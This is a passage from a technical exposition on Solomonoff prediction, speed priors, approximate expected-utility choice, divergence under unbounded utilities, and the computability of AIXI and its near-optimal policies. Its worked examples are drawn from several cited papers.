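M depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program for endless 0s has 20 bits, while a 3-bit program prints ten 0s and then endless 1s. After ten 0s, the 3-bit program has 2^17 times the weight of the 20-bit one, so M predicts a 1 unless other programs outweigh it. Sterkenburg notes that, for any given sequence, one can choose two machines whose probabilities for it differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

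The standard reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. If one machine can simulate another after reading a 50-bit prefix, its M gives every string at least 2^(-50) times the probability that the other's does. Each universal prior dominates every other in this way. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1 according to either prior, their predictions become arbitrarily close (counting the end of the sequence as a possible outcome). If the 0s in the example continue forever, M can favour a 1 at most 20 times. Sterkenburg points out that any two universal predictors still fail to converge to the same predictions on some sequences, though none of those is computable.

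The complaint that M is uncomputable also has a standard reply, which is that an agent can use a computable approximation. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two replies conflict, because computable approximations need not converge to each other.

He leaves open how the agent constructs its approximation, for example by stopping its search for programs after a fixed time. He requires only that the result be computable, so that the agent can calculate its beliefs, and that it be a probability measure, because incoherent beliefs expose the agent to sure losses. Two such approximations, P and Q, might come from different machines or from different ways of approximating the same M. Putnam's argument shows that each gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, but Q may give positive probability to the sequence to which P gives 0.

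For example, let P be Laplace's rule, which gives the infinite sequence 101010… probability 0, and let Q be an even mixture of P and certainty that the sequence is 101010…. P gives the first ten alternating bits a probability of 1/2,772, so after those bits Q gives more than 99.9% probability to the next bit being a 1, while P gives it 1/2. As the alternation continues, Q's probability for the correct next bit rises towards 1, while P's keeps returning to 1/2. Neth uses a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart to show that this is typical. If P gives probability 0 to something that has positive probability under Q, then Q must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving P and Q towards maximal disagreement.

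Laplace's rule is arguably hardly an approximation to M, but the problem remains under a much stricter definition of approximation. Suppose an agent numbers all programs and gives program i a weight of 2^(-i). It uses each program's output as a prediction until the program fails to print its nth bit within T(n) steps, where T is a computable time limit. The agent then replaces that program's later predictions with coin flips. The resulting mixture is a computable probability measure, and raising T includes more of the programs that contribute to M.

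Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that this agent never learns. A second agent does learn it if it has the same list of programs and a time limit long enough for the program that prints the sequence. The two agents therefore disagree forever, although they use the same machine and method.

They do eventually agree on every sequence that some program prints within the smaller time limit, because both learn it. So a defender can guarantee convergence by accepting a narrower class of sequences. Neth considers a requirement of this kind and objects that it assumes more about the world than computability, when Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such extra assumptions. This is a serious objection to calling the approximation universal, but a much weaker one to using it, since by Putnam's argument every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. An agent that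 specifies the class at least knows what it is assuming.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk described a polynomial-time predictor that learns to predict data from a class of simple probability measures, but its user must fix the class's time limit in advance. This is a crude way to choose the class, because a user who allows n^2 steps has no guarantee for a process that needs n^3.

### Speed priors

A speed prior avoids a fixed limit by giving slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original version in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute. They also introduced a variant, S_Kt, that stays closer to M:

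S_Kt(x) is the sum of 2^(-|p|)/t over every minimal program p that prints x, where t is the number of steps p takes to print x.

On the toy machine, program 01 takes 8 steps to print 11, so S_Kt(11) is 1/4 divided by 8, or 1/32. If programs 100 and 101 print their first 0 one step after their 1, they take 21 and 901 steps to print 10. S_Kt(10) is then 1/168 + 1/7,208, or about 0.006. After normalisation, a second 1 has a probability of about 84%, compared with 50% under normalised M. Program 101, which changed the estimate of M's prediction late, has little effect on this probability.

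This discount makes an error bound possible. After T steps, all the programs that haven't yet printed x can add at most 1/T in total to S_Kt(x). A machine can read at most T bits of its program in T steps, so only finitely many programs need to be checked. M has no such bound because a program that prints x after a billion steps counts as much as an equally long program that prints it immediately.

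S_Kt is still a semimeasure. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so the probabilities of all n-bit strings sum to at most 1/n. Normalising S_Kt gives a computable probability measure, as Neth requires, and never lowers the probability of any next bit.

S_Kt predicts well if the observed sequence comes from a reasonably fast program. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits within n^2 steps. Then S_Kt(x) is at least 2^(-100)/n^2. By the argument used for M, S_Kt gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 + 2 log2(n) times, which is 139 times in the first million bits. M's limit was 100 for any n, but this limit rises slowly with n, so S_Kt might keep making occasional mistakes forever.

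Filan and colleagues prove a more general bound for random data. They assume that the true probabilities are estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a program can calculate them to within a constant factor in a number of steps bounded by some power of n. Each prediction costs the agent between 0 and 1. If an agent that knows the true probabilities has an expected loss of L over n bits, an agent using S_Kt has an expected loss of at most

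L + 2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. Suppose the best possible predictor makes 300,000 mistakes in a million bits, and D is 100. The agent using S_Kt then makes at most about 11,150 more, or roughly one extra mistake per 90 bits. The true value of D depends on the process that generates the data, so the agent can't usually calculate this bound for itself.

The main drawback is computing time. The table compares M with the two speed priors. In it, n is the length of the string, and computing a prior means approximating it to within a fixed percentage.

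| | M | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program p that takes t steps | 2^(-\|p\|) | 2^(-\|p\|)/t | About 2^(-2\|p\|)/t |
| Time to compute in general | Not computable | At most doubly exponential in n | At most exponential in n |
| Time on a sequence computable in polynomial time | Not computable | At most exponential in a power of n | Polynomial |
| Proven to predict | All computable measures | Measures estimable in polynomial time | Sequences computable in polynomial time |

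The doubly exponential figure comes from checking long programs. S_Kt(x) can be as small as roughly 2^(-n), so the method needs a T of around 2^n to get a useful estimate. Programs can then be up to 2^n bits long. For a ten-bit string, that is about 1,000 bits, and there are around 2^1,000 programs of that length. Schmidhuber's prior gives long programs much less weight, which reduces the computation time. However, the proof of the loss bound for random data no longer works under it, and Filan and colleagues suspect that the bound itself fails.

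These times are upper bounds, so faster methods may exist, but Putnam's construction shows that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If S_Kt were, one could also compute in polynomial time the sequence in which each bit is the one to which S_Kt assigns lower probability. S_Kt would have to predict that sequence with only a logarithmic number of mistakes, yet it would be wrong about every bit. Filan and colleagues observe that M and the speed priors can each predict a certain class of sequences and therefore lie outside that class.

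Speed priors give a partial answer to Neth. Two S_Kt priors built on different machines both predict any sequence computable in polynomial time with at most a logarithmic number of mistakes, so the bits they predict differ at only a small and shrinking proportion of positions. This agreement is weaker than the convergence between universal priors. It also requires that the data come from a fast process and that the agent have far more computing time than that process.

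### Is an uncomputable prior a useful ideal?

Solomonoff defended the uncomputability of his prior as desirable. Using his own version of the diagonal argument, he concluded that any computable method must permanently miss some regularities. Approximations to M, however, keep improving as long as someone keeps searching for better models. Nobody can know how far an approximation is from M, but he thought that this information "is rarely needed for practical induction". In practice, an agent needs to know how large its future errors will be, and it can estimate this by testing its models on held-out data.

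His search also needs a way to compare models. A model with a description of |R| bits that gives the data a probability of S scores |R| − log2(S), and lower is better. Consider 1,000 bits of which 700 are 0s. A fair-coin model with a 5-bit description scores 1,005. A model with a 20-bit description that gives each 0 a probability of 0.7 scores about 901, of which about 881 bits come from the data. The second model therefore gets about 2^104 times as much weight. The agent can make this comparison without knowing M or the total weight of the models it hasn't found.

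Solomonoff also stopped regarding the choice of machine as a flaw and came to see it as a way for an agent to encode what it knew before seeing the data. This view avoids Neth's dilemma, which applies only to people who want the prior to be objective as well as usable. Neth himself says the dilemma poses no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who expect priors to differ between people.

Even so, Sterkenburg doubts that M offers much guidance. He notes that any computable predictor is an approximation to M under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no predictor until someone chooses a machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine to another. Every computable approximation also loses M's ability to learn all computable patterns, which is what made M attractive. Sterkenburg thinks this leaves little more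 than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to ask which assumptions suit their data.

An agent that tries to use M directly needs a rule for when to stop improving each estimate. If the rule is computable, so are the agent's predictions, and Putnam's argument applies to them. Otherwise, the agent can't follow the rule.

Solomonoff's claim that more searching eventually brings the error as low as possible is correct if the data stay fixed during the search. But an agent predicting a growing sequence has limited time to search before each new bit. If the sequence were built to defeat the agent, testing on held-back data would show that its predictions were poor, and it could then search for longer. If a program decides how much longer, though, the combined method is another computable predictor, and there is a sequence that it too never learns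 to predict. Testing can therefore show an agent that its approximation is failing, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can fix it.

M has been very influential as an ideal. The theoretical agent AIXI uses a version of it to choose actions, and some researchers train neural networks to imitate time-limited versions. Speed priors suggest a more modest use for M, as a benchmark for measuring what a computable substitute gives up. For a sequence from a 100-bit program that takes n^2 steps, replacing M with S_Kt raises the guaranteed limit on mistakes by at most 2 log2(n). Sterkenburg's objection still applies, because S_Kt is justified by a proof about data from fast processes, and resemblance to M would not have been enough. Likewise, an agent can use an error bound for S_Kt to tell how close its estimate is to S_Kt, but not whether its data come from a process that S_Kt can predict.

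## One choice made with approximate probabilities

An agent that can bound the error in its probabilities can often also bound how bad its choices are. In decision theory, an outcome's utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is. The value of an act is its expected utility, the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The simplest case is a single choice among finitely many acts, with all utilities between 0 and 1.

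### How much an approximate choice can lose

Suppose the agent estimates every act's expected utility to within δ and picks the act with the highest estimate. Let a be the act it picks and b the act with the highest true expected utility. The estimate for a is at most δ too high, and the estimate for b is at most δ too low. Since a's estimate is at least as high as b's, a's true expected utility is at most 2δ below b's, however many acts there are.

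For example, suppose the agent must choose between two bets, where winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Each bet's expected utility is then its probability of winning, which the agent knows to within 1/20.

| | True probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 60/100 | 55/100 |
| Bet B | 51/100 | 56/100 |

The agent picks B and gives up 9/100 of expected utility, less than the 2δ limit of 10/100. It could have calculated this worst-case loss in advance by subtracting B's estimated lead of 1/100 from 2δ. If B's estimated lead had been more than 10/100, B would certainly have been the better bet.

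If an act has ten possible outcomes and the agent knows each probability to within 1/1,000, the errors change the expected utility by at most 1/100, because no utility exceeds 1. The agent can make an ε-optimal choice, one whose expected utility is less than ε below the best, by keeping the error δ in each act's expected utility below ε/2.

An agent that chooses using approximate probabilities needs an error bound. Suppose one ticket wins with probability 3/5 and another wins if a random program halts on the toy machine from the second section, for which Ω is 3/4. An agent that estimates Ω from the programs that have halted by step 9 gets 1/2 and picks the first ticket, which lowers its chance of winning by 3/20. If it waits until step 50, it can confirm that the second ticket is better. But if Ω had been less than 3/5, watching programs halt would never have confirmed that the first ticket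 was better.

### Exact choice would decide halting

An agent can make the loss as small as it likes by using more precise probabilities, but no general method always finds the better act. Suppose one bet wins with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + x_p, where x_p is 2^(-t) if program p halts at step t and 0 if it never halts. A program can compute both probabilities to any precision. A method that always chose the better bet, and chose the first bet in a tie, would choose the second bet exactly when p halts, so it would solve the halting problem. If the method chose the second bet in a tie, we could change that bet's probability to 1/2 − x_p, and the method would then choose it exactly when p never halts.

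Allowing either choice in a tie doesn't help. We can replace x_p with the signed number from the first section, which is positive if p returns "yes", negative if p returns "no" and 0 if p never halts. A method that always chose a best bet would choose the second bet if p returns "yes", the first if p returns "no", and one of the two if p never halts. This would give the kind of program that the argument about Dedekind cuts ruled out.

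However, these mistakes cause only small losses. If p is still running after 20 steps, x_p is at most 2^(-21), so choosing the first bet loses less than one part in two million. A large loss is possible only if p halts early, which is easy to check.

### Choices that depend on the program

An agent that accepts a small loss can always finish. It computes each expected utility to within ε/3 and picks the act with the highest estimate. But when two acts are nearly equal, its choice can depend on which program supplies the numbers. Suppose both bets win with probability 1/2, and the program for the first bet's probability always returns exactly 1/2. One correct program for the second bet's probability returns 1/2 + 2^(-n) at precision n, and another returns 1/2 − 2^(-n). The agent chooses the second bet if it uses the program that overestimates, and the first bet if it uses the one that underestimates.

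No reasonable method that works from approximations can make its choice depend only on the true probabilities. Suppose the first bet wins with probability 1/2 and the second with probability q. Any reasonable method chooses the first bet when q is 0 and the second when q is 1. If its choice depended only on q, there would be a boundary value with different choices arbitrarily close to it. But the method reads only finitely many approximations before choosing, and all numbers close enough to the boundary can have approximations that begin the same way, so it would have to make the same choice for all of them.

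This looks irrational, because the agent's choice depends on a bet's description as well as its value. The agent might also be exploitable, if it would pay a small fee to swap one bet for another and then pay again to swap back. It can prevent this by swapping only when the new bet's estimate, after the fee, exceeds the old bet's estimate by more than 2δ. Every swap it accepts is then a real improvement, so no series of swaps can return it to its original bet with less money.

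Even with this rule, two agents with the same beliefs and utilities might choose differently because they use different programs. In an exact tie this is harmless, since expected utility theory allows either choice. In a near tie one of them makes a mistake, but it loses less than ε, and the agent chooses ε. It would be irrational to lose more by avoiding the mistake than by making it. These losses can add up over a long series of choices, so the agent may need more precision.

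### Estimates that don't add up

Approximate probabilities can also be incoherent. Suppose the probability of A is 0.30, and an agent with a δ of 0.01 estimates 0.31 for A and 0.71 for not-A. If it treats these as fair prices for bets that pay $1, a bookie can sell it a bet on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent loses 2 cents whatever happens. The two estimates always add up to within 2δ of 1, so the sure loss is at most 2δ dollars on the pair, or δ dollars per bet.

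The same limit applies to any collection of bets. If each price is within δ of a coherent probability, each $1 bet has an expected loss of at most δ under those coherent probabilities. A guaranteed loss can't exceed the expected loss, so no bookie can guarantee a profit of more than δ per dollar staked. This limit doesn't protect an agent with beliefs about every program, because no program can approximate a coherent assignment over all those statements even to within 1/4.

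Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, addresses the complaint that standard Bayesianism classifies people's degrees of belief, or credences, only as coherent or incoherent. She and Glauber De Bona argue that credences closer to coherence are better. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, describes this as a standard for evaluating people's beliefs rather than a rule for them to follow.

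Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates the case with someone who has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. A bookie can buy a $1 bet on each from him for a total of 40 cents, so he is certain to lose 60 cents on $2 of stakes, or 30 cents per dollar. His inaccuracy, the sum of the squared distances of his credences from the truth, is 0.68 whichever way the coin lands. If he raises both credences to 0.21, his inaccuracy falls to 0.6682 and his sure loss to 29 cents per dollar. Both keep falling until he reaches 0.5 and 0.5, the nearest coherent credences.

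But suppose he knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Konek gives him a choice between two options:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at the known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If he uses his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses G. Once that credence rises above 1/3, he chooses F, so moving to 0.5 in both heads and tails eliminates his sure loss but makes his choice worse. His original credences also conflict, because he would choose F if he used only his credence of 0.2 in tails. He would do better to keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails towards 0.8. Once his credence in tails passes 2/3, he chooses G whichever credence he uses.

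Konek concludes that vulnerability to sure losses is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He keeps Staffel's general strategy but measures guidance directly, by the quality of the choices that credences lead to. He shows that if the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. His example also shows why the 2δ bound refers to the right probabilities and not merely to coherent ones, because credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent but in this example each is wrong by 0.3.

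### When utilities have no limit

Suppose an agent knows the probability of winning a bet to within one in a billion. If winning has utility 1, the error in the expected utility is at most a billionth. If winning has utility one trillion, the same error in the probability can change the expected utility by 1,000. For any fixed precision, a large enough prize can make the error in the expected utility as large as you like.

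An agent that knows the largest possible utility can keep the error in its expected utilities small by computing probabilities more precisely. If there is no largest utility, this may be impossible. An agent that approximates probabilities to within 2^(-n) can't rule out a probability of 2^(-n) for an outcome with utility 4^n, which would add 2^n to the expected utility.

Under a universal prior, the exact expected utility may not even exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives an unknown environment a whole number as input and receives a whole number as output. It has tested finitely many inputs. His theorem has two conditions:

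1. The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits its data, and a program can compute a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities from the environment's program. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
2. The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output.

If a computable utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any untested input does not converge. Expected utilities always converge when the utility function is bounded.

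The proof uses a variant of the busy beaver function. For an untested input k, let B(j) be the largest output on k of any of the first j programs that halt on it. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function bounded B from some point on, someone could write a program that looks up its own number in the list and outputs more than the bound for that number.

For each program, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches all the data so far. On input k, the environment runs the program and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large as the program's result. The construction is mechanical, so a lower bound on the environment's probability can be computed. Let 1/q(j) be the smallest of these lower bounds for the first j programs. Since q is computable, B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, some environment has a utility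 of absolute value at least B(j) and a probability of at least 1/q(j). The expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of absolute value at least 1, so it can't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with a utility that depends on its infinite sequence of observations. The prior must meet a similar condition. The utility must be "computably unbounded" from above, meaning that a program can look at finite beginnings of sequences and certify arbitrarily high lower bounds on the utility of every sequence that begins that way. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if the utility is also computably unbounded from below.

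The environments in this proof produce the same observations whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected utility therefore includes the same enormous terms, so we can't use expected utility to rank even an obviously good policy above an obviously bad one.

For the Solomonoff prior M, a comment on Christiano (2022), *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives a shorter argument that doesn't need busy beavers. Suppose utilities are never negative, and a program picks a number k with probability 2^(-k), then searches for an outcome with utility at least 2^k. This is a version of the St Petersburg game, in which each k contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. M dominates every computable measure, so each k still contributes at least some fixed positive amount under M, and the expected utility is infinite.

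### Bounded utility and other repairs

De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest solution. If utilities lie between 0 and K, hypotheses with a total probability of r can change the expected utility by at most r × K, so the sum converges. But under M, an agent still can't generally compute r for the hypotheses it hasn't yet examined.

A bound on utility also has odd consequences for someone who always wants more of a good thing. Suppose N good centuries have utility 1 − 2^(-N). An agent sure of ten good centuries would refuse to exchange them for a 99.9% chance of endless good centuries and a 0.1% chance of none, because the exchange would lower its expected utility from about 0.99902 to 0.999. Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utilities by far the easiest solution, but he notes that this is a claim about people's preferences, which they may not be free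 to change.

His own argument shows that the conflict doesn't depend on universal priors or even on utility functions. Suppose there are outcomes X_0, X_1, X_2, … such that a 50% chance of the next outcome, with X_0 otherwise, is always better than the current outcome for certain. Suppose also that a lottery gives X_0 with probability 1/2, X_1 with probability 1/4, X_2 with probability 1/8 and so on. Replacing each prize with a 50% chance of the next prize, and X_0 otherwise, improves every part of the lottery. But X_0 then has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, X_1 has probability 1/4, and all the other probabilities are also unchanged, so the lottery is better than itself. Avoiding this contradiction means giving up either such sequences of outcomes or the principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole.

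Some commenters on Christiano's post would keep unbounded utilities but make very good outcomes improbable enough for expected utility to converge. For example, if outcomes with utility 2^k have a total probability of at most 4^(-k), they contribute at most 2^(-k) to the sum. But such a prior can't dominate every computable measure, because it gives too little probability to the St Petersburg game. It also makes the agent's beliefs depend on what the agent wants.

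De Blanc lists other ways to keep expected utility finite, including using a smaller set of hypotheses or an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. His theorem doesn't apply because no program can certify arbitrarily high lower bounds on these lengths.

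Even with bounded utilities, an agent using M must decide what to do about programs that stop printing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) contrasts two interpretations of the missing probability, as a chance of death or as total ignorance about what comes next. On the toy machine from the previous section, after a first 1, M gives probability 1/3 to another 1 and 1/3 to a 0, leaving 1/3 missing. Suppose bet A has utility 0.9 if the next bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0, while bet B has utility 0.45 either way. If death has utility 0, A is worth about 0.33 and B is worth 0.30. A cautious, ignorant agent could instead assume the worse result for the missing third, which makes A worth about 0.37 and B worth 0.45. More precise estimates of M wouldn't settle which bet to choose.

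### Values for events instead of worlds

A utility function can be bounded and still be uncomputable. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) gives the example of an agent that gets utility 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A complete world is an infinite string such as 000100…, where the 1 marks the day the agent presses the button. For the string 000…, a program would have to output a number close to −10 after reading finitely many 0s. But the next bit could still be a 1, which would make the correct utility 10.

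Demski argues that this is a problem only if agents must calculate expected values from the utilities of complete worlds. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, he proposes assigning values directly to events, which can be anything the agent can think about. Complete worlds need not exist in this framework. The main requirement is that the value of an event equals the average value of its parts, weighted by their probabilities given the event.

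For example, suppose the agent initially gives probability 1/4 to first pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, and 1/2 to never pressing it. The value of its situation starts at 0. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button has fallen to 1/9, and the value to about −7.8. Pressing the button at that point has value 10, so the agent presses it, without ever having to evaluate an infinite string.

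A review published with Demski's post objects that this works only because the example has convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that coin flips choose a program, and someone presses the button on day n if the program halts at step n. A program can compute the probability of any finite history, but the probability that anyone ever presses the button is Ω, so the value of the situation is the uncomputable number 20Ω − 10. The reviewer also doubts that agents need uncomputable utility functions.

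Demski's preferred version uses logical induction to revise the agent's expectations. He admits that if delay has real benefits, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still expecting to press it eventually. This belief would be false, but the agent might never discover a contradiction in it.

Assigning values to events also doesn't remove the problem of divergence. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 5 to a St Petersburg game that gives utility 2^k with probability 2^(-k). The first six outcomes contribute 1 each, or 6 together. The remaining outcomes have a total probability of 1/64, so the averaging rule gives them a value of −64, even though each has a utility of at least 128. Any other finite value leads to the same absurdity once the contributions counted add up to more than that value.

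## Choosing actions over time with an uncomputable prior

An agent that acts repeatedly has to consider how each action will affect its later observations and choices. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical agent that does this with a universal prior. It predicts the way Solomonoff's method does and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter worked out how closely a program can approximate it.

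### The definition of AIXI

At each step, the agent chooses one of finitely many actions and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

An environment assigns a probability to each sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions up to that point. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. Like M, these environments are semimeasures, so some probability may be missing after some histories. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of all of them, written ξ:

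ξ(percepts given actions) = the sum of w_ν × ν(percepts given actions) over every environment ν.

Each weight w_ν is positive, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is lower semicomputable, like M, and it dominates every environment in the class.

Later rewards count for less. A discount γ_t multiplies the reward at step t, and the discounts have a finite sum. For example, if γ_t is 2^(-t), a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. The value of a policy after a given history is its expected discounted future reward, divided by the sum of the remaining discounts so that it lies between 0 and 1. AIXI is any policy that has the highest possible value under ξ after every history.

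Discounting also ensures that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter give an example without discounting in which the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

### Why no version of AIXI is computable

The proof resembles Putnam's argument about prediction. Suppose a program computes a policy π that is optimal under ξ. We can then write an environment μ that runs π alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match those of π, and a reward of 1 forever from the first step at which they differ. Since π is computable, μ is too, and it has some positive weight w in the mixture.

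Suppose AIXI follows π in this environment and so receives a reward of 0 at every step. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, so the value it assigns to π falls towards 0. But μ assigns probability 1 to each of those percepts, so its weight never falls below w. If μ is the true environment, departing from π brings a reward of 1 forever, so departing is worth at least w. Once the value of π falls below w, departing is better, which contradicts the assumption that π is optimal.

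This argument works for every universal machine and every way of breaking ties. However, it doesn't rule out a nearly optimal computable policy, because the weight w depends on the program for π and could be much smaller than any loss the agent cares about.

### Ties that never settle

AIXI could still be limit computable, which would mean that some program's guesses about the best action after each history eventually stop changing. The definition allows ties between actions and uses a value function that ignores any history that ends, and either feature can prevent this.

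If two actions have different values, any estimates that converge to those values will eventually rank the actions correctly. If the values are tied, the estimates may never settle into a fixed order. Suppose the estimate for action A is always 0.5, while the estimate for action B alternates between slightly above and slightly below 0.5 as it converges. Either action would be fine, but a program that picks the one with the higher estimate will keep switching between them.

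Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which ties are as hard to detect as this suggests. In a simplified version, the agent's observations specify a program n, and the agent then makes one choice:

- **Action B** pays 1 at every later step.
- **Action A** pays according to a hidden number i, which has probability 2^(-i). It pays 1 at every later step if program n ever prints at least i digits, and nothing otherwise.

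If program n prints infinitely many digits, both actions have a value of 1. If it prints exactly d digits, A has a value of 1 − 2^(-d), so B is better. An agent that chooses A in a tie therefore chooses A exactly when program n prints infinitely many digits. As the first section showed, no program can guess whether this happens and eventually settle on the right answer for every n.

The difficulty here comes from the tie-breaking rule. An agent that always chose B would never lose anything.

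### Counting only histories that continue forever

Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon causes a more serious problem. It takes all histories of length m, multiplies the discounted rewards in each by the probability of the whole history, adds up the results, and lets m grow. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. A history that ends before step m adds nothing to the sum, so even the rewards the agent received before the end don't count.

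Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action B gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without any further reward. No history that begins with A lasts beyond the first step, so the iterative value of A is 0. The iterative value of B is positive, so the agent chooses B and receives 0.01 instead of 1. It would choose B for any positive reward, however small.

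The recursive value removes this fault. It multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving that reward, whatever happens afterwards. A then counts for 1 and B for 0.01, so the agent chooses A. The two definitions agree whenever the environment is certain to continue forever, but ξ always assigns some probability to it ending.

The recursive value is also easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so looking one step further ahead never lowers the expected total. A program can therefore approximate from below both the total that starts with a given history and the probability of that history. Dividing the total by the probability gives a limit computable value, as it did for the predictions of M.

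Under the iterative definition, looking further ahead can also lower the total, because some histories turn out to end. The same problem arose for the version of M without finite-output programs, which is not limit computable on some machines.

The table shows what a program needs for its guesses about the agent's actions to settle when the agent discounts an infinite future. The symbols give each policy's place in the arithmetical hierarchy. Δ2 is the limit computable level, and at each higher level the program can use correct answers to harder questions.

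| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | Answers about which programs print infinitely many digits (Δ4) | Answers about halting (Δ3) |
| AIXI, recursive value | Answers about halting (Δ3) | Nothing extra (Δ2) |
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Nothing extra (Δ2) | Nothing extra, and no guessing (Δ1) |

These are upper bounds. On some universal machines, neither of the ε-optimal entries for AIXI can be improved by a level. Leike and Hutter show only that exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value is at least as hard as the halting problem on some machines, which leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds.

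### What missing probability means for an agent

The recursive value treats missing probability as a chance that the interaction ends, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains it the same way. Wyeth and Hutter, who offer the alternative of reading it as ignorance (see the previous section), know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

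Their "perilous" environment shows how much this can matter. The agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but each time it chooses 2, half of the probability is lost before the reward arrives. The discount is 2^(-t). The table compares always choosing 1 with always choosing 2.

| Treatment of missing probability | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 |
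|---|---|---|
| The interaction ends | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Scale up the remaining probabilities | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the reward at step t arrives with probability 2^(-t), so always choosing 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. In the second row, the agent assumes the worst possible future for any missing probability. Because the smallest possible reward is 1, that future still gives a reward of 1 at every step, and choosing 2 becomes the better policy.

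Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first two treatments agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst possible future then gives no reward, just as an ended interaction does. In that case, AIXI's recursive value fits either interpretation.

The two interpretations lead to different behavior again when every reward is negative. An agent that interprets missing probability as termination will seek out missing probability, since ending the interaction stops the losses, while an agent that assumes the worst will avoid it. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to scale up the probabilities instead.

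The choice also affects computability. If the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable and utilities are continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, then the worst-case value is lower semicomputable too. The termination value may not be lower semicomputable when there are negative rewards. This matters little for the result about ε-optimal policies, which requires only that the value be limit computable.

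### Near-optimal choices in the limit

Leike and Hutter's main positive result is that, with the recursive value, some ε-optimal policy for AIXI is limit computable. They call a policy ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the best possible value.

If every action's estimated value is accurate to within less than ε/2, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses less than ε on that choice, by the 2δ bound from the previous section. But the program has no test for when its estimates have become that accurate, and its guess must settle on one action even when two tie. Leike and Hutter make the guess settle by rounding values to a grid. A simpler method is for the program to keep its current guess until another action's estimate is more than ε/2 higher.

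The guesses eventually settle. After some time, every estimate stays within ε/8 of the true value. From then on, each change of guess raises the true value of the chosen action by more than ε/4. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the guess can change only finitely many times. The final guess has an estimate at most ε/2 below the highest, so its true value is at most 3ε/4 below the best.

This bounds the loss from one choice, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent will make similar errors at later steps too. Suppose each reward counts for 1% less than the one before. Every day the agent chooses between rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, and the choice has no effect on later days. Choosing 0.50 once lowers the value by only 0.0001, because one day makes up 1% of the discounted future. An agent with a tolerance of 0.0002 per choice could therefore choose 0.50 every day, for a total loss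 of 0.01, or fifty times the tolerance.

The agent can prevent this by reducing its tolerance over time. Suppose that at step k it chooses an action whose value, if followed by optimal play, is less than ε × 2^(-k) below the best. Its first choice loses less than ε/2. It then fails to follow the best continuation exactly, which loses less than ε/4 at step 2, less than ε/8 at step 3, and so on. Later losses affect only the rewards that remain, so they can't count for more when judged from an earlier step. The total loss is therefore less than

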